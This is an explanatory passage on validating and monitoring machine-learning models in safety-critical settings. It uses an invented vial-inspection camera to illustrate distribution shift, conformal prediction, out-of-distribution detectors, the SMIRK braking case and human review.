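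The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question the model will help answer, describes the model's role, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish that the output is credible, carries out the plan, records the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate for its role. If it is not, the company can gather more evidence, reduce the model's role, or change the model.

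The FDA assesses risk from two factors, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the evidence must be strong. In another example, which is close to the invented camera, a model checks the fill level of injectable medicine in vials. A wrong volume could harm a patient, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release, which reduces the model's influence.

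The FDA issued the framework as a draft, and the agency's timetable for AI policy has since become less predictable. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left, although the acting commissioner still called AI a top priority. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, so a final version may have a different title. A plant that relies on the framework should check for a final version and record which version it used.

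The framework sets no sample sizes, so the plant has to set a threshold and a confidence level for each risk level. TÜV AUSTRIA likewise lets developers choose a stricter significance level for critical requirements, based on how much risk they are willing to accept. For a cosmetic scuff, the vial plant might accept a 95% catch rate at 95% confidence, which requires testing at least 59 vials. For a defect that could injure a patient, it might require a 99% catch rate at 99% confidence, which requires at least 459.

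The same camera can have more influence over one defect than another. It has less influence over cracks, provided the plant has shown that the later leak test catches cracks the camera misses. No step after the camera can find a particle in the liquid, so the plant may need its largest test for particles, even if it considers cracks more dangerous.

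## Testing on shifted data

A test result describes only the conditions in which the plant collected the examples, however large the test is. A test on 3,000 defective vials from one glass supplier gives a precise catch rate for that supplier's glass but weak evidence about any other supplier's. To support a claim about other conditions, an organisation has to test on shifted data, which has a different distribution from the training data.

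### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and right answers y factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Each kind of shift changes one of these factors. The examples come from the invented vial line.

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A new lamp makes every photograph bluer, but a cracked vial is still defective.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. In a bad batch, 2% of vials are defective instead of 0.2%, with the same kinds of defect in the same proportions.
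- **Concept shift:** p(y | x) changes, as when the quality department starts to count scuffs as defects.

Schweighofer and colleagues define covariate and label shift in this way. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds that concept shift typically moves the boundary between answers, so the model may have to relearn the task. For example, if scuffs become a reason to reject a part, a camera trained to accept them will still do so, even if it works well under new lamps.

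Label shift can harm patients without changing the camera's sensitivity. Suppose the camera catches 97% of defective vials. On an ordinary day, it misses 6 of 200 defective vials. If 2,000 of a day's 100,000 vials are defective, it misses 60. The camera meets its 95% criterion on both days, so the plant also needs a limit on the number of defective vials that get through.

The plant can detect covariate shift without labels by comparing new photographs with those from training. Average brightness is a poor basis for the comparison, because a lamp that brightens one side of the vial and darkens the other can leave the average unchanged. Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then test whether each number is distributed differently in the old and new images, correcting for the number of tests. A positive result shows that the images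 have changed, but not whether the model does worse on them.

Label shift shows up indirectly, in the model's outputs. In the example, the camera rejects about 1,190 vials on an ordinary day and 2,920 on the bad day. A lamp that made good vials look cracked could cause the same rise, so someone has to examine a sample of the rejected vials to find the cause. Concept shift can be detected only with fresh labels.

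Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. Glass from a new supplier may look different, crack more often and crack in different shapes.

### Ways to build a shifted test

| Design | What a good result shows | Main doubt about validity |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole sites, machines, suppliers or later periods | The model coped with a real change, including parts of it that nobody listed | Whether the next site or supplier resembles the one held out |
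| Change a physical condition on the line | The model copes with that condition on the same vials | Whether the staged change resembles the natural one |
| Corrupt photographs with software | The model tolerates that image operation | Whether the operation resembles what happens in the camera |
| Simulate the process | The model handles the simulated cases | What the simulator leaves out |
| Reweight existing results | The model would probably do well with a different mix of cases | Whether each type of case still looks the same |

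**Holding out whole groups.** If the invented plant has four glass suppliers, its engineers can train on glass from three, test on glass from the fourth, and repeat this until each supplier has been held out once. That gives four results, whether they test 100 vials from each supplier or 1,000. The results describe the training method more than the installed model, because the engineers will probably train that model on glass from all four suppliers. For medical devices, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) calls reliance on a single site generally inappropriate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be suitable.

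A low score on a held-out group doesn't prove that the shift caused it, because the new examples may be harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten data sets with real shifts, illustrates this with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. The researchers therefore trained one model on European fields and another on a mixture that included North American ones, then tested both on the same photographs of North American fields. The first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%. Because the test photographs were the same, the 13.7-point difference reflects the shift and not harder photographs.

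**Changing physical conditions.** The vial plant can photograph the same 300 defective vials at several lamp brightnesses, so that any change in the catch rate comes from the lamp. The change made for the test has to resemble the one that happens in use. Dimming a new lamp may not change its colour in the same way as three years of ageing, so old lamps from the storeroom make a better test.

Conditions can also interact. For example, brightness, glass, conveyor speed and vial size at three levels each give 81 combinations. *Statement 26* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests combinatorial testing, which samples from the possible combinations, when testing them all is not feasible. Nine well-chosen combinations include every pair of levels from different conditions, but they can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

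**Corrupting photographs.** Software can darken, blur or add noise to thousands of photographs in minutes, at any severity. The results only sometimes carry over to real changes. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstood artificial corruptions but not a change of data set, and a method that improved robustness on ordinary photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images. They also cite a case where training with artificial blur improved results on photographs with real blur.

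The vial plant can test whether darkening photographs with software is a fair substitute for using an old lamp. It would photograph 100 defective vials under an old lamp and a new one, then darken the new-lamp photographs. The substitute is fair if the camera misses largely the same vials in the darkened photographs as under the old lamp. If it misses different ones, a good score on darkened photographs is weak evidence that the camera will still catch defects as the lamp ages.

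**Simulation** is most useful when the real situation is dangerous or rare, such as a child running in front of a car. Engineers could also generate images of vials with cracks of every length and angle. The images contain only the effects that someone programmed, so engineers cannot learn that condensation hides cracks from a simulator that leaves out condensation. The plant can test the simulator by recreating vials it has already photographed and comparing the camera's decisions on the real and simulated images. Physical tests are still needed when the system passes in simulation, and a simulated failure is a good reason to run one.

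**Reweighting** needs no new vials. Engineers multiply each test result by a weight w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x), so that cases which will become more common count for more. In this invented example, particles rise from 10% of defects to 60%:

| Defect | Caught in test | Share in test | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 177 of 180 | 60% | 20% |
| Badly seated stopper | 88 of 90 | 30% | 20% |
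| Particle | 27 of 30 | 10% | 60% |

The measured catch rate is 292 of 300, or 97.3%. Reweighted to the expected shares, it falls to about 93.2%, below the 95% criterion. This estimate is less precise than the original because 30 vials carry 60% of the weight, so the 300 vials provide about as much information as 79 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't account for anything absent from the test, such as a new glass, because there are no results to weight.

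### A pooled score that hides a failure

Suppose the invented plant tests its camera on defective vials from its usual glass suppliers and adds some from a new one.

| Glass | Defective vials | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 985 | 98.5% |
| New supplier | 50 | 41 | 82.0% |
| Together | 1,050 | 1,026 | 97.7% |

The pooled rate of 97.7% meets the 95% criterion, but the rate for the new glass falls 13 points short. The new glass makes up less than 5% of the test, so it has little effect on the pooled rate. If the camera had caught only 13 of the 50 new-glass vials, the pooled rate would still have been just above 95%.

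Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result, even with a sample of only 50 vials. A camera that really caught 95% of defects in the new glass would do this badly less than once in 1,000 tests. If the plant moved all its production to the new supplier, the camera would miss about 36 of the 200 defective vials each day, compared with the 10 that human inspectors miss.

Before choosing a remedy, the plant should find out why the camera misses defects. It can mix the 50 defective vials with good ones and have the inspectors check them. If the inspectors catch 48, the defects are visible and the model has not learned to recognise them. If they catch only 41, as the camera did, the glass itself may hide defects, and a better lamp may help more than further training.

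- **Restrict the claim to familiar glass.** The plant must also enforce the limit, for example by having the line's software block the camera whenever a batch uses the new glass. Inspectors would check those batches by eye. The FDA similarly notes that poor performance in a subgroup may narrow a device's intended use.
- **Retrain the model with defective vials of the new glass.** The engineers then need fresh test vials, such as 59 with no misses or 124 with at most two. They must also repeat the test on familiar glass, because retraining may have made the model worse there.
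- **Add an inspection for vials of the new glass that the camera accepts.** To bring the total to 95%, inspectors must catch at least 72% of the defective vials that the camera misses. Their usual 95% may not hold for vials that are this hard to judge. If the new glass accounts for a fifth of production, they would have to look at almost 20,000 vials a day.

It would be dishonest to raise the score by testing another 1,000 vials of familiar glass. At the same catch rates, the pooled score would rise to 98.1% without helping anyone who receives medicine in the new glass. The PIC/S draft Annex 22 requires manufacturers to document, investigate and fully justify any failure to meet acceptance criteria, so the plant should document the 82% result whichever option it chooses.

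### Three earlier results

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial program that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random stay with sepsis above a random stay without it, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5, and the developer had reported a substantially higher AUC.

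The gap came partly from the move to a new hospital and partly from different definitions of sepsis. The researchers used criteria from American public health and insurance authorities, while the developer's definition rested on treatment and care, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The comparison therefore mixes a change of site with a change in which patients count as having sepsis, which resembles concept shift. An auditor who compares two validation studies should first check that both define a case the same way. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUCs at other hospitals ranged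 from 0.47 to 0.83.

Test data can shift even when people try carefully to prevent it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took 10,000 images from the same website and a similar period, and gave hired workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, of which chance could explain only about one. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

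Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that years of tuning models to the old test did not cause the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and selecting only the easiest of them brought scores almost back to the original level. The ranking of the models barely changed. Test scores can therefore be useful for choosing among very different models even when they poorly predict how often the chosen model will be right. Rankings are less dependable among near-identical models, such as the 50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds. For the vial plant, a score of 95.5% on one collection leaves too little margin to claim 95% on the next.

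Koh and colleagues found substantial drops in performance on all ten of their data sets. Models that detect tumours in tissue slides were right 93.2% of the time on slides from hospitals in the training data and 70.3% of the time on slides from a new hospital. The accuracy of code completion fell from 75.4% to 67.9% on projects outside the training data. The team also tried three training methods that other researchers had designed for shifted data. All three did worse than ordinary training on the tumour slides, and only one of the ten data sets showed a clear improvement.

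Koh and colleagues deliberately chose data sets with large drops in performance, so these results do not show how often real shifts do harm. They left out several real shifts that made little difference, including a change of location for object recognition in self-driving cars.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Every site had first adjusted the new model to its own past patients, so the study does not show how the model would perform without that adjustment.

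The sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait for a score of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. A good AUC at both sites would not have revealed this, because AUC measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold.

Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the developer advises against using scores from that period if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

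Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to their own task. They hope the training data was varied enough for the model to work at a new site. The evidence from pathology, where models analyse microscope images of tissue, is mixed. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) examined ten models and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. When the models confused two types of cancer, it was often because images from the same centre resembled each other. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attributes such differences between centres to staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory procedures.

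*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a larger comparison of 20 pathology models. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Correcting for staining and centre differences did not eliminate the drop in performance at other centres.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested eight foundation models for satellite images and found that performance fell by roughly 15 to 20% on new places, sensors and periods. Pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage over pretraining on ordinary photographs. In its separate test with artificially corrupted images, the models pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than those pretrained on photographs, so their confidence scores were a poorer guide to when they were wrong.

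Models that read tables of data can lose little performance on shifted data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers three data sets, on credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. Models pretrained on real data lost an average of 0.019 in AUC, and a few others did slightly better on the shifted data.

A supplier's statement that its camera uses a large pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that the camera will handle any particular shift. The vial plant still has to test the camera on the new glass. Such testing is also needed outside hospitals. Schweighofer and colleagues cite industrial inspection models that failed after the system configuration changed, and chemical measuring systems that needed recalibration when the experimental set-up changed.

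### Shifts that nobody imagined

An organisation cannot deliberately test for a shift that nobody has thought of. Suppose the invented vial plant tests its camera with old lamps, new glass and a shaking conveyor. A cleaning company then switches to a spray that leaves a thin film on the lens, and faint cracks no longer show in the photographs. Even a longer test plan might not have included this film.

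One response is to limit the claim to named shifts. The claim "The system detects at least 95% of cracked vials at 70% to 100% brightness, on glass from four named suppliers, with a clean lens" is still true after the spray dirties the lens, since it covers only a clean one. This keeps the safety case accurate but does not protect patients, because the line will keep running until someone notices that the lens is dirty.

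Hazard analysis makes such surprises rarer. Engineers can follow a vial from the filling machine to the reject arm and ask at each point what could change, who could change it and how that would alter the photograph. For medical devices, the questionnaire from Team-NB and IG-NB includes similar questions on whether the manufacturer has assessed the risks of use in a different patient population or environment, and of training data that do not match the actual patients. Maintenance logs, purchasing records and complaints from other plants suggest further changes to consider, and interviews with the cleaners might have identified the spray.

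Testing on held-out sites and later periods is another partial answer, because their data contain changes that nobody had to identify in advance. For each of the last ten changes on its line, the vial plant could train a model only on data from before the change and test it on data from afterwards. If none of the ten changes broke the model, the plant could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 26% of such changes would. This modest claim assumes that future changes will resemble past ones.

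The remaining protection is to detect unfamiliar conditions during operation and stop or call a person. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system fails safely under unforeseen conditions, so they want components to report "unknown". A detector has an easier task than the model because it only has to flag that the photographs look unusual, not find the crack behind the film. One detector may also respond to many different causes.

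But evidence about the detector has the same gap. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors require the organisation to define scenarios with unfamiliar inputs and to test the detector on samples from each, so the tests cannot cover scenarios the organisation has not defined.

The objection therefore rules out any claim that a model is robust to shifts in general. A plant can still claim robustness within stated bounds if it can show how it chose them and what happens outside them. It should record the possibility of an unlisted shift as a residual doubt, and a named person should accept that doubt.

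### Judging the choice of shifts

Koh and colleagues kept only the shifts that lowered performance. A manufacturer has the opposite incentive, so an auditor should ask for every shift the engineers tried, with dates, not only those in the final report. PIC/S helps by requiring manufacturers to document their criteria and reasons for selecting test data. If a plant held out data from one of its four glass suppliers, the auditor can ask why it chose that one and request the results for the other three.

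The next step is to compare the list of tests with the list of hazards. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends tracing test cases to requirements, design and risks to find gaps. Any hazard that no test covers needs an explanation. If a test doesn't correspond to a listed hazard, it may have been included because the camera was sure to pass it.

Severity needs an outside reference, such as the plant's own records. Suppose the log for the invented line shows that lamps fell to 74% of their original brightness before anyone replaced them. The engineers tested these levels:

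| Lamp brightness | Cracked vials caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 85% | 97% |
| 70% | 96% |
| 55% | 81% |

A report that stopped at 85% would contain only good results and would not cover the lamps the plant used. The test at 70% covers them with a small margin. The failure at 55% is also useful because it shows that the test can detect a weak camera and that the limit is between 55% and 70%. If a camera passes every shift with almost no change in its score, the auditor can ask the engineers to increase the severity until the camera fails. They can also run the same tests on an earlier version of the model with a known weakness, and if that version also passes, the tests were too easy.

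A test can also be too severe. No camera can find a crack in complete darkness, so a failure there is no reason to distrust a camera at 70% brightness. The tested range should extend beyond the worst recorded condition by a margin that reflects how quickly the plant would detect and correct a problem.

An auditor who still suspects that the plant chose shifts the model would pass can add one during the visit. On the vial line, this might mean fitting the oldest lamp in the storeroom and running 60 numbered defective vials past the camera. The engineers could not have tuned the model to this test because they did not know about it.

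## Catching errors in operation

A model will make some mistakes in use however well the plant tests it, and some will come from conditions that nobody thought to test. Error capture means intercepting wrong outputs before they cause harm and recording those that get through, so that the plant can check whether interception works.

Suppose the invented vial camera catches 98.5% of the 200 defective vials filled each day, so it misses 3. If a monitor catches 80% of those, 0.6 get through a day, or about 4 a week. If the monitor tends to miss the same defects as the model and catches only 20%, 2.4 get through a day, or about 17 a week.

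### What auditors ask

Most of the questions below come from the questionnaire by Team-NB and IG-NB. Those about the "undecided" output, confidence logs and review records follow the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S.

| Task | Question | What a reviewer can try or ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | What does the system do with an input that does not meet the specification? | Its response to a damaged file and to an empty vial holder |
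| Interception | Which outputs are valid, and what keeps the output within that range? | Its response to a score of 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Interception | How fast must the output arrive? | Where a vial goes if the answer comes too late |
| Interception | What does each self-test check, and what happens when one fails? | The record of the last failed self-test |
| Interception | When does the model answer "undecided"? | How the plant chose the threshold, and how many vials it affects |
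| Interception | Do users check the results or trust them blindly? | How many planted errors the users found |
| Recording | What confidence score did the model give? | The log entry for a vial that the reviewer picks |
| Recording | What records does human review leave? | Cases in which a reviewer overruled the model |
| Recording | What information about errors does the manufacturer collect after release? | Last year's known misses, and how each came to light |

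If the reject arm moves only when it receives a "reject" signal, vials pass uninspected when the computer is too slow. A safer design rejects every vial unless an "accept" signal arrives in time.

Self-tests also need a plan for the vials that passed inspection before a failure was detected. If the plant runs known defective vials past the camera every eight hours and one test fails, it has to hold back about 33,000 vials filled since the last successful test. With hourly tests, it would hold back about 4,200. If each test uses ten typical defects, a healthy camera that catches 98.5% of them would miss at least one in 14% of self-tests, causing false alarms. Using ten obvious defects would prevent these false alarms, but the self-test would then detect only gross faults such as a failed lamp.

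### Confidence scores and abstention

Most classifiers produce a score along with each answer. In the vial example, the score is the model's estimate of the probability that a vial is defective. The plant might reject vials with high scores, accept those with very low ones, and have the model abstain on the rest, which go to an inspector.

Scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that one in ten vials with a score of 10% is defective. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gives every vial a score of 0.2% is perfectly calibrated, because 200 of every 100,000 vials are defective, but its scores do not distinguish cracked vials from sound ones.

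Calibration is also hard to check where it matters most. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 10,000 vials in the lowest score range is defective, the plant would have to examine about 30,000 of them and find none defective. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were often overconfident, and that a simple correction fitted on held-out data removed much of the problem. The correction may not last if the data change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that calibration generally got worse as the data moved further from the training data.

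Adelard advises nuclear operators never to read a confidence value as a probability or to use it in reliability calculations. The value comes from the same model whose answer is in doubt, so whatever misled the answer may also have misled the score. This is a good rule for safety calculations, but abstention needs something weaker than a true probability. It works if the model's errors tend to have less confident scores than its correct answers, and the plant can measure that directly. These results are invented:

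| Share of vials sent to inspectors | Vials per day | Missed defects among them | Missed defects still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Moving from 1% to 5% means inspecting another 4,000 vials a day to reach 0.3 more defects, or about 13,000 vials for each additional defect. The model is confidently wrong about the remaining defects, so no practical threshold will flag them for inspection.

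### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. For the vial camera, the method has four steps:

1. The plant collects 199 defective vials that played no part in training.
2. The model gives each one a score, where a higher score means more suspicious.
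3. The engineers sort the scores and take the third lowest as the threshold.
4. On the line, the camera accepts only vials that score below the threshold. Everything else goes to an inspector or into the reject bin.

If nothing distinguishes a new defective vial from the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The camera accepts the new vial only if it takes one of the three lowest places, and the chance of that is 3/200, or 1.5%. With n defective vials and the k-th lowest score as the threshold, the chance of a miss is k/(n + 1). To guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, the plant would need at least 999 defective vials.

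The guarantee has several limits that an auditor should know:

- **It needs exchangeability.** This means that the old and new vials could swap places in the sequence without changing the probabilities. The condition is weaker than the independence that Schweighofer and colleagues assume for test scores. For example, vials drawn at random from one batch are exchangeable even if they share a cause of cracking. An ageing lamp breaks the condition, because the new vials always come under an older lamp than the calibration vials did.
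- **It is an average.** A miss rate of 1.5% overall could mean no missed cracks and many missed particles. It is also an average over possible sets of 199 vials. In about 6% of such sets, chance would give the plant a threshold with a true miss rate above 3%.
- **It must cover the right group.** Many applications guarantee that the answer is right for, say, 99% of all inputs. On this line, a camera that accepts everything already meets that standard, so the plant has to calibrate on defective vials separately.
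- **It does not limit the workload.** A poor model can meet the guarantee by flagging half of the good vials.

Some newer versions adjust the threshold as conditions change, but they need the right answer soon after each decision. On the vial line, operators rarely find out whether an accepted vial was defective.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those the model was built to handle. One common type uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder learns to rebuild images like those in its training set, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar input.

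Such a detector could flag a film of cleaning spray on the lens, but it is much less likely to flag a faint crack that the model has missed, because the crack alters only a few pixels and the rest of the photograph looks like thousands of others.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) tested this difference by comparing how well monitors recognised unfamiliar images with how well they stopped the model's wrong answers. Monitors that did very well on the first task could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors on that task did not identify the best one for the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs has learned only what distinguishes those two animals. It may confidently call an aeroplane a cat, so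 neither its confidence nor its internal values reliably show that the image is strange. The paper also found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

Defenders can reply that no single detector needs to find every kind of error, and that a detector for strange inputs can work alongside a confidence threshold for difficult ones. Guérin and colleagues also want better monitors, and propose judging them by the wrong answers they stop. By that measure, a simple method may be enough. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods across several kinds of failure and found that the classifier's ordinary confidence score did best overall.

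Adelard concludes that operators should not rely heavily on these detectors at present. It notes that a detector learns what is normal from the training data, so gaps in those data affect it too. The vial plant can still use one to catch a dirty lens if it tests the detector on that fault, but it also has to count false alarms. Researchers often report the share of normal inputs a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unusual ones. A share of 5%, which may look good in a paper, would mean 5,000 wrongly flagged vials a day on this line.

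### SMIRK: a monitor that also rejected pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows the AMLAS method. The researchers also released the software and data, so outsiders can check the argument against the results.

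When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules check whether the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if both checks pass. The autoencoder is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. The team considered this hazard especially difficult to control because the driver cannot counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

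An independent group of engineers tested the model on 208,884 images that had played no part in its development.

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | Model with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK failed its requirement on false detections without the autoencoder. Adding the autoencoder brought SMIRK within both limits but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

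Nearly all of the extra misses involved one figure. The test data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training. The autoencoder added 2,546 misses for men, which here means the construction worker, and 13 for the woman. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same set of scenarios, so about a third of the images at that distance should show the worker. That puts his miss rate at roughly 8%, above the 7% limit that SMIRK met on average. Borg and colleagues set the limit for all pedestrians together, so SMIRK did pass by their criterion, but a separate limit for each figure would have exposed the high miss rate for the worker.

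The developers had little warning, because on their internal test data, which contained images of two other figures, the autoencoder raised misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193. The design also made a wrong rejection more serious, because an object rejected once stayed rejected in every later image.

An auditor could find another discrepancy by comparing the safety case's requirements with its results. One requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five images, the model must not miss a pedestrian more than once. This allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the limit used in the results is 3%. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of sequences failed, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% that the requirement allows. Without the autoencoder, 0.13% failed.

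In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided all but two collisions. These results apply only to clear daylight on a country road with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and speeds up to 70 km/h. The unfamiliar objects in the test were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The autoencoder rejected them all, but that is weak evidence about how it would treat a deer or a plastic bag.

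Whether a rejection is safe depends on what the system does next. When SMIRK's autoencoder rejects an image, the car does not brake. If a similar detector on the vial line sent unfamiliar vials to the reject bin, wrongly rejecting one would waste medicine but harm nobody.

### Simple monitors outside the model

Adelard describes an architecture in which simpler equipment watches a less trusted AI component and takes over when something goes wrong. It distinguishes monitors by what they observe:

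- **Environment monitors** check that the inputs and surroundings stay within the tested range. On the vial line, this could be a light meter beside the lamp.
- **Health monitors** watch the model's internal state, for example its confidence. They depend on the model and share many of its weaknesses.
- **Behaviour monitors** check the outputs against fixed limits. The vial line could stop if the camera rejects fewer than 0.1% or more than 1% of a batch.

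Every monitor needs a recovery plan, such as stopping the line or handing over to a person. Adelard recommends keeping the system inside an operational envelope, a set of conditions in which it is both safe and known to work well. A tight envelope is easier to monitor but reduces the benefit of using AI. An operator that cannot monitor a condition reliably may be able to control it instead. For example, installing better lighting may be easier than writing software that recognises a badly lit photograph.

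These monitors cannot check whether the camera judged a particular vial correctly. If a simple rule could recognise every crack, the plant would use that rule instead of the model. Rule-based monitors work much better where checking an answer is easier than finding it. If an AI system proposes valve settings for a cooling circuit, ordinary software can simulate each proposal and block any that would overheat the circuit, so the AI may fail often without causing harm.

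### Human review

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then keep records of the review and monitor the operator's performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, a person may have to check every output. Human review can make up for reduced testing only if people notice the model's errors.

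People who check an AI system's output often fail to catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The quality staff who approved every rating from the incident tool that Bhandari described may also have trusted the tool when it was wrong.

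Rare errors are also harder to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching for target objects in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. On the vial line, a monitor that flags 1% of output sends 1,000 vials a day to inspectors. Even with a good monitor, those vials contain only 2.4 of the missed defects, so an inspector would look at more than 400 vials for each one.

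Several measures can make review more reliable. Inspectors can judge a flagged vial before they see the model's answer, so the answer does not influence them. The plant can mix known defective vials into the queue, which makes defects less rare and lets the plant measure how many the inspectors find. It can also limit how long each review session lasts. An auditor should check that the staff have time to do the work, because a new vial passes the camera about every 0.9 seconds. Checking every output would require as many inspectors as the plant had before it bought the camera.

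Adelard adds that reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves. A few years after the camera replaces manual inspection, the plant may have no inspectors with recent practice, which would leave it without a working fallback. Regular manual shifts would preserve the skill, at some cost.

### Why independence must be shown

A monitor's overall score says little about how many of the model's errors it stops. Suppose the vial plant tests the camera and a monitor on 2,000 defective vials:

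| | Vials | Flagged by the monitor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the camera | 1,970 | 1,594 | 81% |
| Missed by the camera | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |

The monitor catches only 20% of the 30 defective vials that the camera missed. The supplier's claim that it detects 80% of defective vials is true, but that figure includes vials the camera had already rejected, and flagging those again doesn't help the plant.

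Human inspectors can also miss the same defects as the model. In the invented comparison of inspectors and camera on 400 defective vials, the inspectors missed 24 and the camera missed 12. If their misses were independent, about 12 × 24 / 400 = 0.7 vials would get past both, but 4 did. The inspectors caught 94% of the defective vials but only 8 of the 12 that the camera missed, or 67%. If they do equally well on flagged vials, they will find 1.6 of the 2.4 missed defects in their daily queue. The other 0.8 will leave the line along with the 0.6 that the monitor never flags, for a total of 1.4 defective vials a day. If the plant had assumed that inspectors catch every defect they receive, it would have predicted 0.6.

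Engineers call this common-cause failure, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once. An auditor can look for it by listing what the model and the monitor share. If both use the same photographs, one reflection can hide a crack from both. If engineers trained both on the same labelled vials, both may miss a type of defect that was absent from those vials. If both depend on the same computer or power supply, one failure can stop both. For medical devices, Team-NB and IG-NB ask how the device stays safe after a single fault and whether the AI's output also triggers alarms or controls risks.

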